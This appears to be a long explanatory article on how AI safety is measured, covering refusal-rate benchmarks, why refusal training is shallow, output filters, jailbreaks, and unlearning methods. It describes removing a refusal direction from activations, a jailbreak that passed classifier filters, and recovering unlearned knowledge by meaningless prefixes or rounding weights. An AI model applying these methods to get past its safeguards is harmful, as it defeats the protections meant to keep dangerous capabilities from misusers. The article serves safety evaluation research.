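A worst case is hard to measure, and most safety tests report an average instead. The most familiar average is the refusal rate, the share of dangerous requests that a model declines to answer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass rates of this kind.

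### How a refusal rate is produced

To calculate a refusal rate, a tester needs a set of dangerous requests and a grader that labels each response. The grader may be a program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but it is often another language model with written instructions. Many benchmarks also count a harmless answer as a pass, so their scores mix refusals with answers that were too vague to cause harm.

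Changing the test can raise a model's safety score without any change to the model. Suppose a model refuses 180 of 200 requests, a rate of 90%. If the tester adds 200 cruder requests and the model refuses them all, the rate rises to 95%. If the tester then switches to a grader that counts an answer as unsafe only when it contains specific, usable details, and this grader counts 15 of the 20 answers as safe, the score rises to 395 out of 400, or almost 99%.

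Real benchmarks differ by more than this. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks that all draw on AI companies' usage policies and paired each one's requests with each one's grader, testing all 25 combinations on 13 open models. Each model answered each request once, and all five graders scored the same answers. For one benchmark's requests, its own grader rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while another benchmark's grader, which looks for specific harmful details, rated only about 12% unsafe.

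Changing the grader typically moved a model's score more than changing the requests did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points against 9.9. This held for eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample was small. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank across combinations of requests and grader, but the rank of one model fine-tuned for finance ranged across nine places. The benchmarks' rankings were also much more similar for some harms than others, with an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy, where it is less clear what a harmful answer looks like.

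The grader matters most when nearly every answer passes, because the remaining variation comes from borderline cases. On the AILuminate benchmark, graders judged 94% of responses safe. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variation in the benchmark's scores to the choice of grader, and another 16.7% to graders disagreeing about particular responses. But the grader isn't always the largest source of variation. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), one AI model questioned another and a third scored the conversation for concerning behaviour. The model under test explained more of the variation in those scores than the questioner or the grader did.

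Measured safety also depends on the form of the question. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same questions with and without a list of answers to choose from, and their safety scores differed by about 5 to 20 points. The two forms needed different graders, so some of the gap may come from the grading. Gringras also found that a grader that only looked for key phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings. These benchmarks covered problems such as bias and flattery, not weapons, but on dangerous requests a phrase detector can also wrongly count "I can't recommend this, but here is how it works" as a refusal.

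Models with similarly high scores can also differ greatly in safety. A model that passes 95.7% of a test fails 43 times as often as one that passes 99.9%. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from school examinations that accounts for the difficulty of each question, and finds that two models with these scores can be nearly five standard units apart in underlying safety.

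Yu and colleagues suggest weighting the results by how often people really make each kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. About 5 in 10,000 real requests concern self-harm, and 14 in 10,000 involve hate or toxicity. At those refusal rates, the model would fail to refuse a request about self-harm about once in every 90,000 real requests, and one involving hate or toxicity about once in every 15,000. The calculation helps estimate what ordinary users will come across, but it doesn't help much with attackers, who don't choose their requests at random.

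All these improvements would make the refusal rate a more accurate measure of what a model tends to do. It still wouldn't measure what the model can do, which depends on what the training did to the weights.

### What refusal training changes inside the model

In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning adds only a thin "wrapper" to small models trained on artificial tasks, where they could examine the mechanism behind each ability. These models weren't chatbots with safety training, so the result only gave researchers a reason to look for the same pattern in refusal.

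In 2024 Qi and colleagues found something similar in the way models begin their answers. A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and each choice depends on the text so far. At any point in an answer, researchers can compare the probabilities that a safety-trained model gives to the possible next tokens with those from the base model, which has had only pretraining. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

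D = Σ P(t) log₂[P(t)/Q(t)],

where P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the trained model and the base model give to token t, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two agree. Suppose that for the first token of a reply to a dangerous request, the trained model gives a 98% chance to a word that begins a refusal and 2% to a word that begins an answer, while the base model gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is then about 3.1 bits. If the two models give the same probabilities for the fiftieth token, the divergence there is zero.

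Qi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. As *ShallowDefend* (2026) summarises their finding, almost all of the difference between safety-trained models and base models is in the first few tokens of a response. So an attacker who gets a model past those tokens gets the rest of the answer from something very like the base model.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Language models tend to continue a text in the way it began. Once a refusal has started with "I'm sorry, but", even the base model can finish it, so there is little for training to correct in the later words, and the model's predictions for them hardly change. The paper proves a version of this for two standard kinds of safety training, on example answers and on preferences between pairs of answers.

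Newer training methods can move the difference between a safety-trained model and an unaligned version to a later point. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer it. The difference is then spread across the assessment and is greatest around the decision, which removes an easy target for attackers. After the decision, the difference gradually shrinks, so the training still seems to control whether the model answers rather than what it could say.

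A model may also retain an internal signal that its answer is harmful even when it doesn't refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal stays clear throughout a harmful answer, and that researchers can read it by inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn. Defenders can use the signal to stop the answer, but it isn't evidence that the model has lost the dangerous knowledge.

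The third well-known result, by Arditi and colleagues in 2024, concerns the model's internal activity. As a model processes a request, each layer of the calculation produces a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues compared the average point for harmful requests with the average for harmless ones. The line from one average to the other gave them a direction, r, which they scaled to length one. They could then remove from any point x the part that lies along this direction:

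x′ = x − (x · r)r.

For example, removing the component of x = (3, 4) along r = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction in this way throughout a model, it mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction instead made it refuse harmless ones.

Subtracting a direction gives stronger evidence about whether fine-tuning removed a behaviour than talking to the model could. The subtraction adds no knowledge of biology, so anything the model then gets right must have been available in its weights.

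Later researchers have revised the claim that there is only one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, forming cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and of questions too vague to answer. The directions were clearly different, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical. But adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything.

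Removing directions gave more varied results. Without the safety direction, the model largely stopped refusing on safety grounds, but it still declined about 30–50% of requests that were too vague or asked for things it couldn't do. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusal much more widely. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core, but that each kind also has parts of its own.

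Models may recognise harm through a different mechanism from the one that makes them refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

Accounts of refusal have therefore become more complicated since 2024, but none of these revisions suggests that refusal training erases what a model knows. Most of the detailed evidence comes from fairly small open models (Joad and colleagues studied models with seven to nine billion weights), because outside researchers can't examine the largest commercial ones in this way.

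### Filters leave the weights alone

An output filter leaves the model's weights unchanged, even if it blocks every dangerous answer. We therefore know, without looking inside the model, that any information the weights held is still there and that relearning takes as many steps as it did before.

If we compared many filters the way medical researchers compare many trials, the rise in the block rate (the surrogate) could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percentage points, but the fall in recoverable ability (the true endpoint) would always be zero. The refusal rate of a filtered model also fails Prentice's test, because a filtered model and a model that never learned the material could have identical refusal records but differ completely in what someone with the weights could recover.

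According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Someone who tested only Fable could easily conclude that the model can't do things that Mythos customers use it for.

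A company can also change the block rate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the first version of the safeguards, which passed queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had deliberately made them cautious, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% because they were catching too many harmless questions, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It kept the restrictions on fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. A test of how often Fable declined biology questions would have given very different results before and after the change, although the change was to the safeguards rather than the model.

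Filters can distort tests of ordinary ability in the same way. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic's results for version 5.1 put Fable 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, even though their weights were identical. The cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

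Filters are among the best protections available for a model that people can reach only through a company's service. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one filter that checks requests and another that checks the answer as the model writes it. Its designers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, the "constitution", and used it to generate examples for training the filters. The company can revise the list when a new threat appears, without retraining the main model.

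*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the first version of its classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the updated system, participants found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different requests.

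The next generation, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, examines each answer together with the conversation that led to it. According to a summary by United Nations University, a first check that needs little computation uses the model's internal activity to send about 5.5% of exchanges to a more thorough check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the system refuses about one in 2,000 exchanges in normal use and uses a fortieth of the computation of a comparable earlier design. Experts spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it, in about 198,000 attempts. None found a method that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

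That is an achievement, since most people who want to misuse a model have neither 1,700 hours nor expert help. But filters only reduce the risk; they don't eliminate it. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) compared three kinds of filter that could query the model only a limited number of times per request. Every design let some harmful answers through, and the number depended on the details of the design.

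### Measuring knowledge and compliance separately

A low rate of dangerous answers can come from ignorance, refusal training or a filter, so one remedy is to measure what the model knows as well. FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried this with four models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. It measured their knowledge with the chemistry questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test on subjects related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are harmless enough that models usually answer them. FAR AI then rewrote them as requests that someone trying to build a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

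| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 knew about the same amount of chemistry, but GPT-4o was more than three times as likely to comply. Testing only knowledge would have missed this difference, and testing only compliance would have grouped o1 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which knew much less. If the safeguards failed, o1 would have more to offer an attacker than Gemini 1.5 Pro would. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* therefore concludes that o1 appears safe to offer through a controlled service, provided that OpenAI keeps the weights secure.

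FAR AI argues that companies should publish results from both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier results show how much harm the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole the weights, and the later ones show whether the safeguards work, including against people trying to defeat them. Without the earlier results, a company may credit its safeguards for results that are due to the model's limited capabilities, and then rely on the same safeguards for a more capable successor. When FAR AI compared companies' practices, OpenAI had published both sets of results for o1, Anthropic had published only those from before safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google had published only those from after safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

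The comparison is more useful as an illustration of the argument than as a measurement of the four models. FAR AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so it gave the knowledge test to the finished products. A model that had learned to hide its knowledge of chemistry would have scored as if it lacked that knowledge. FAR AI also chose its cut-offs for concern, 60% on the knowledge test and 20% compliance, purely for illustration. The four models come from three companies and differ in many ways besides their refusal training, so the table can't show how a change in one model's refusal rate would affect what an attacker could recover from it.

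### What jailbreaks can show

A jailbreak tests more directly whether the ability remains. If a model normally refuses a question but answers it correctly after a change of wording, the ability was there all along. One success is enough to refute a claim of removal, provided the answer is right, luck can't explain it, and the prompt didn't supply the information. On a multiple-choice test, where guessing earns some marks, a tester therefore needs a good score across many questions.

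Failure is much harder to interpret. Suppose 1,000 attempts all fail. If each attempt independently had a chance p of succeeding, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)^1000,

which falls below 5% once p is greater than about 0.3%. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that attempts of this kind succeed less than three times in a thousand. But the calculation treats the attempts as random draws from a fixed pool, and a method that nobody has invented yet isn't in the pool. Ten thousand more failures with the old methods would reduce the estimate for those methods and reveal almost nothing about a new one.

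Such evidence can go out of date quickly, as happened with Anthropic's filters. A few months after the company reported its 1,700 hours of testing, its researchers published *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 28 jailbreaks. Most hardly ever got past the filters then in use, but an automated search called Boundary Point Jailbreaking got 92–100% of a set of 25 harmful biology requests past the filter, depending on the model.

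The two results don't flatly contradict each other, because the earlier testers had to obtain detailed answers to eight questions, while Zhu and colleagues counted the exchanges the filter failed to block and measured answer quality separately, on harmless questions. An automated search would probably also need many queries, which gives a company the chance to notice it and close the account. Still, the later result showed within months that the earlier one was not a limit on what attackers could do.

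A developer who tries ten weak attacks can report better results than one who tries ten strong ones, even if the second developer's model is safer. Failed attacks are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe unless the attackers used the best available methods and had time to adapt them to that model's defence.

### Why compliance is not recovered ability

A jailbreak is useful to an attacker only if the model's answer is good, which is difficult and dangerous for researchers to check when the question is about weapons. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They made models refuse these questions, through either an instruction or extra training, and then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals. They compared each model's accuracy under the jailbreak with its accuracy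 before it was made to refuse.

The researchers couldn't retrain Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they reworded the maths questions. For example, a question about adding one and one became one about adding one bomb and one bomb. The model's existing safety training made it refuse about 93% of these questions. To make sure the odd wording alone wasn't causing mistakes, the researchers wrote a matching set about unicorns and other harmless oddities, and kept only the questions whose harmless versions the model could answer.

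The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

tax = (B − J)/B,

where B is the original model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. One version of Llama 3.1, an open model made by Meta, originally got 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems right. One jailbreak had a tax of 91%, which means that only about 8% of the answers it obtained were correct. A grader that counted any answer as a success would have recorded a serious breach, but the attacker would have received mostly wrong answers.

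Other attacks barely reduced accuracy. A direct counter-instruction restored the original accuracy when the refusals came from an instruction, and fine-tuning the refusals away also preserved most of it. This shows that the ability had survived the refusal training and that the larger drops in accuracy came from the attacks themselves. How often a jailbreak got an answer was also a poor predictor of how good the answers were. On the bomb questions, some attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

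An estimate of how much an attack recovers should therefore combine both quantities:

R = (share of questions answered) × (1 − tax).

If two attacks both get answers to 99% of questions, one with a tax of 26% recovers about 73% of the original performance, and one with a tax of 91% recovers about 9%.

A 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues found that more capable Claude models lost less accuracy when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues had found about the same loss in larger and smaller versions of Llama 3.1, which suggested that jailbreaks would keep spoiling the answers of more capable models. Zhu and colleagues tested five recent Claude models on biology questions and scored each jailbreak by whichever of ten ways of asking worked best. Averaged over the attacks, the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while the most capable, Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning, lost 7.7%.

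Part of the explanation is that 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the request in a code. Weaker models often failed to decode it, while stronger ones could decode it and still answer the question. The studies also used different attacks and model families, so the earlier measurements could still be right. But the newer result is the better guide to current models. Even after a typical jailbreak, Opus 4.6 scored higher than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

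Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the attack that got past the filters, was also one of the least damaging to the model's answers. It reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by just 2%, and versions that evaded the filter more successfully did no more damage. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less useful when they argue that it is safe to release.

Across all five models, jailbreaks still reduced accuracy by about 12% on questions that mainly tested memory and by about 22% on the test that needed the most reasoning. In a preliminary experiment where a version of Opus 4.6 had to carry out a longer task rather than just answer questions, the average loss was 40%. The study tested only Claude models, using harmless biology questions, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the results carry over to dangerous requests.

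A low score after a jailbreak is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, since the attack itself may have impaired its answers. The score gives a minimum for what the weights contain, and a better attack may raise it. This is one reason to test a version of the model without refusal training, which Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to make available to researchers.

Even a correct answer may not make an attacker more dangerous if a search engine would have supplied it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring what a model adds to people's own abilities, using the ratio

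U = (performance of people with the model)/(performance of people without it).

If volunteers complete two steps of a safe substitute task with ordinary tools and six with the model's help, U = 6/2 = 3. Vaccaro and colleagues would also test the model alone, to see whether the volunteers contributed anything or only passed on its answers. Such experiments are slow and expensive, and the substitute task itself needs validating. But they can distinguish a jailbreak that produces alarming text from one that helps somebody do something they couldn't do before.

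## Unlearning scores on knowledge tests

Unlike refusal training and filters, unlearning is meant to reduce the knowledge itself. Developers usually cite a low test score on the forbidden subject and a steady score on everything else as evidence that it worked. The low score is another surrogate endpoint. It is harder to distort than a refusal rate, because a tester can read which answer the model gives the highest probability even if the model would decline to write it. But unlearning can still lower the score while leaving the knowledge recoverable.

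### How the methods work

Most unlearning methods train a model to reduce a single number, the loss, which has two parts:

L = L_forget + λ L_retain.

L_forget falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, L_retain stays low as long as the model still does well on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between the two losses.

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. Both parts of its loss use p(y|x), the probability that the model gives to a text y after a prompt x:

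L = E_forget[log p(y|x)] − λ E_retain[log p(y|x)],

where E is an average over the texts in each set. The trouble is that a logarithm has no lower limit. Cutting a probability from 1% to 0.1% reduces the loss as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%, so training keeps pushing long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Without the retain term, this can wreck the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that plain gradient ascent brought a model's score on the forget set down to zero, and its score on the retain set too.

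Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as it takes effect. Ordinary preference training shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same question, whereas NPO uses only worse answers, which it takes from the forget set. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before the treatment. If r is the text's probability now divided by its probability then, the forget loss is

L_forget = (2/β) log(1 + r^β), averaged over the forget set,

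where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. At the start r = 1, and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, it has dropped to about 2% of that strength by the time the text is a hundred times less likely. Ren and colleagues cite a proof that NPO drives a model towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does.

Gradient difference and NPO both measure forgetting by the model's output, so any change to the weights that makes the forget set unlikely will satisfy them, whether or not the model still contains the information.

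Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead. The developer picks one layer of the model and a random direction u, which stays fixed. Training then pushes the layer's activity on hazardous text towards a point in that direction, and holds its activity on ordinary text close to what it was before:

L = E_forget‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α E_retain‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².

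Here h(x) is the layer's activity in the model being trained, h₀(x) is its activity in the frozen original, c sets the size of the target vector, and α has the same role as λ. If training succeeds, the later layers receive much the same meaningless signal for every hazardous passage. RMU adjusts only a few neighbouring layers, leaving most of the model's weights unchanged.

### How researchers score them

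The standard test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), it has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Researchers usually take the model's answer to be whichever letter from A to D it gives the highest probability. They check for side effects with general tests such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from law to physics.

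Academics and consultants wrote the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), at a cost of more than $200,000. Publishing dangerous facts would have helped attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to those facts or is closely related to them. Li and colleagues then used the questions to test CUT, a close relative of RMU that pushes a model's activations in a direction associated with being a novice. In Zephyr, an open model with seven billion weights, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while accuracy on MMLU slipped from 58.5% to 57.0%.

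Because guessing earns marks, these percentages understate the change. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, correct for it with

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75.

CUT reduced Zephyr's corrected accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 0.54 to 0.06, a drop of almost 90%. The model's corrected score on MMLU, which measures general performance, fell from 0.45 to 0.43, a drop of less than 5%.

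An average over 57 subjects can hide damage to a few of them, however. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the forget set. Results also vary between models. Atil and colleagues combined forgetting and general ability into one score, which RMU raised from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral but did not change on Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5. Other researchers used RMU to reduce a version of Llama 3 to 28% on the biology questions, so the results probably depend a lot on how carefully the developer tunes the method.

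Li and colleagues also tested whether WMDP can stand in for more dangerous knowledge, using 122 biology questions they had removed from the public test as too sensitive. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that WMDP reflects how a model would answer riskier questions, but both sets measure the same kind of performance, so the result isn't evidence that knowledge can't be recovered from a model with a low score.

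TOFU, the other common benchmark, uses invented facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers teach a model about all the authors, then try to make it forget some of them. No model can have learned about these authors elsewhere, so the researchers can also train a second model on only the remaining authors and compare the two. The drawback, as Ren and colleagues point out, is that the model learned the facts through brief fine-tuning just before unlearning. Such facts are less connected to the model's other knowledge than facts learned in pretraining, and almost any further training might make the model lose some of them.

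### Near-chance accuracy without ignorance

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* that a version of Zephyr treated with RMU gave a valid letter answer to only about 40% of the multiple-choice biology questions in WMDP. About 40% of those valid answers were correct. On general questions, the same model gave a valid letter 95% of the time. A model that knew no biology could still choose a letter, so RMU must have disrupted the way the model answers.

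The final score then depends on how the tester scores the invalid answers. In this case, 37% of the answers were valid, and 39% of those were right. If the tester counts the invalid answers as wrong, accuracy is 0.37 × 0.39, or 14%, far worse than guessing. If the tester gives each invalid answer the 25% that a guess would earn, accuracy is 30%, and the model appears to know almost nothing.

One possible explanation is that the model still gave the right letter the highest probability but failed to write it. Jang and colleagues checked this by reading the four letters' probabilities. On the questions where the model gave no valid answer, the most likely letter was right only 25% of the time. They conclude that formatting problems rarely hide knowledge and count RMU among the more robust methods.

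The claim about formatting seems right, but the result doesn't show that the knowledge has gone. RMU scrambles the model's activations partway through its computation, before it computes any answer probabilities, so its choice of answer letters would be at chance even if the earlier layers had recognised the subject.

An experiment with a variant of RMU suggests that this can happen in practice. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes RMU's random vector as noise that obscures a model's access to what it knows. In the paper's variant, the target for hazardous text is the original activity plus a fixed random vector, h₀(x) + c·u. If training hit this target exactly, subtracting the vector would recover the original activity and all its information. Yet Zephyr's average score on the hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, about what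 guessing would give. With a vector associated with truthfulness instead of a random one, the score fell to 28.2%.

Disruption may also explain a result that Li and colleagues took as a sign of resilience. They ran an automated search for jailbreaks against a larger model treated with CUT, using one biology question and one cybersecurity question. After more than seven hours, the treated model was still producing gibberish, whereas the search had quickly jailbroken the untreated model. A model that had only lost the relevant knowledge would more likely have given fluent wrong answers.

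### Changing only the question

Rewording a question can expose knowledge that survived unlearning, just as a jailbreak can after refusal training. Ren and colleagues describe an early case from TOFU in which gradient ascent taught a model to fail on one particular wording of a question. The model invented an answer when researchers gave it the full question, but answered correctly when they gave it only part of the same question.

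Jang and colleagues tried this more systematically, with eight unlearning methods. They turned WMDP biology questions into poems and conversations, stripped out the technical terms, translated them into other languages, and added irrelevant text before them. RMU held up well, and Zephyr's accuracy after RMU unlearning stayed between about 27% and 33% on every version of the questions.

Zephyr scored about 30% after unlearning with a method called ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), and most rewordings of the questions made little difference. But when Jang and colleagues put a passage of meaningless Hindi, with no biology in it, before each question, accuracy rose to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the untreated model. After correcting for guessing, that is 78% of the original performance. Translating the questions into Hindi recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and meaningless English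 or Latin raised it only to about 40%. Nobody has explained why the Hindi passage worked so well, but it also worked on ELM versions of Mistral and Llama 3. An average over all the rewordings would have made ELM look about as good as RMU, even though the Hindi passage alone undid most of ELM's effect.

Questions can also approach a fact indirectly. A model that no longer gives Tom Cruise's nationality may still name the continent that his country is in, which requires knowing the country. Researchers call these multi-hop questions. In August 2026 Qian and colleagues published a benchmark with six kinds of them, and used it to test six unlearning methods on three open models. They measured forgetting as

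forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after treatment)/(accuracy before treatment),

so that 100% means the model lost everything and 0% means it lost nothing.

On Llama 3.1, gradient ascent reached 72% on direct questions but only 33% on questions the model could answer by ruling out alternatives. A second method estimates how learning the forget set changes the weights, then subtracts that change. It reached 59% on direct questions and 28% on questions that reason backwards from a consequence that turned out to be false. With a third method, which shifts the model's attention away from key words, accuracy on these backward questions rose.

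The pattern isn't universal. On Llama 3.1, RMU blocked indirect questions much better than direct ones, with a forget quality of 81% for questions that involve ruling out alternatives and 22% for direct questions. But when Qian and colleagues tried to recover the lost answers, they usually recovered more of those to multi-hop questions than to direct ones. For example, after unlearning by gradient ascent, sampling several answers instead of taking the most likely one brought back 42% of the lost answers to direct questions and 56% of those to multi-hop questions.

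Part of the gap may come from guessing. There are far fewer continents than countries, so a model that has lost someone's nationality will often guess the right continent. If guessing alone kept accuracy at 30%, down from 90%, forget quality would be 67% even though the fact was gone. Testing a model that never learned the facts would show how much guessing contributes.

Some attacks supply the answer themselves. An attacker with the weights can adjust the numbers that represent words inside the model, rather than choosing the words, until the model gives the desired answer. Ren and colleagues cite a finding that this can make a model produce text it has never seen, so a successful attack is weak evidence of what knowledge remained after unlearning.

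### Rounding the weights

Zhang and colleagues recovered knowledge without changing the questions or giving the model anything to learn from. They only stored its weights less precisely. People do this routinely, because a model with rounded weights needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. The technical name is quantisation, and its simplest form rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

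Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w|/2^(N−1).

Here N is the number of bits used to store each weight, and max|w| is the largest absolute value of any weight in the group. If that value is 200, the step is 25 with four bits and about 1.6 with eight. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33, four-bit rounding sends both values to 25, which erases the change. Eight-bit rounding gives about 29.7 and 32.8, so the change remains.

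Unlearning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, because developers use small training steps and a retain term to protect the rest of the model. Across the methods with a retain term, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits. Rounding to eight bits made little difference, as expected from its finer steps.

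In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels. They gave it passages to continue and scored, from 0 to 100, how closely its continuations matched the real text.

| Model | Full precision | After four-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 13.0 | 75.6 |
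| NPO with a retain term | 12.4 | 70.9 |

At full precision, the two treated models show slightly less knowledge of the novels than the model that was never trained on them. After rounding, the treated models can reproduce most of what the untreated model can, while the model never trained on the novels can reproduce no more than before. The surrogate score clearly fails Prentice's test, because three models with almost the same score differ greatly in how much can be recovered from them.

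As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose taking larger steps, but only in the parts of the model most involved with the forget set. This protected against rounding in several cases, but the results depended heavily on the settings. It also cut one model's score on a test of general factual knowledge to zero.

In later results, the effect of rounding varied by unlearning method. When Qian and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1, it brought back 86% of the lost answers to direct questions after gradient ascent, 82% after NPO and 59% after RMU. It brought back only 4% after PALU, a newer method that acts on the opening words of an answer, but PALU halved the model's score on a test of reasoning. Even when rounding doesn't bring answers back, the knowledge may still be there, because large changes to the weights can hide knowledge too.

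### Flaws in the tests themselves

Multiple-choice tests can also understate forgetting, because a model can often find the right answer without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. When they gave three language models the options without the questions, the models got between 50% and 55% right. All three were right on 405 of the questions, almost a third of the test.

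Because of these shortcuts, a model that doesn't know the material may score above 25%. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models on filtered text, and the one with the strictest filtering scored 40% on the full test and 49% on the 405 questions with shortcuts. Some relevant text may have slipped past the filter, and knowledge of general biology would also help. Even so, a treated model that scores 25% may be doing worse than if it had never been trained on the material, which again suggests disruption.

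O'Brien and colleagues made two repaired versions of the test. One drops the 405 questions and keeps the other 868. On these, the strictly filtered model scored 35% and an unfiltered model 43%, compared with 40% and 53% on the full test. The other version never shows the model the options together. It takes each possible answer in turn and calculates the average log-probability of its words,

score(a) = (1/n) Σ log p(aᵢ | question, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁),

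where a₁ to aₙ are the n tokens of the answer. The option with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n stops the length of an answer from deciding the result, and the model can't compare the options with one another. This format is called cloze scoring. It doesn't suit questions with options such as "all of the above", so O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions and kept 1,076.

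On the cloze version, the filtered models did score at chance. Circuit breaking, which, like RMU, redirects a model's internal activity on harmful text, gave slightly lower scores than filtering on the multiple-choice questions but slightly higher scores on the cloze questions. A developer could therefore make either method look better by choosing which format to report.

Tests with written answers have a different weakness, which is that many of them, including TOFU, score an answer partly by how many words it shares with a reference answer. In an example from Qian and colleagues, the question asked whom the wizard prison Azkaban is for, and the expected answer was "magical criminals". A reply about witches and wizards who have committed crimes scored 0.12 out of 1. If a treatment makes a model phrase its answers differently, such a test will record forgetting where there is none. Qian and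 colleagues used another language model to judge the answers, which avoids this problem but adds the judge's own mistakes.

### When suppressing the answer is enough

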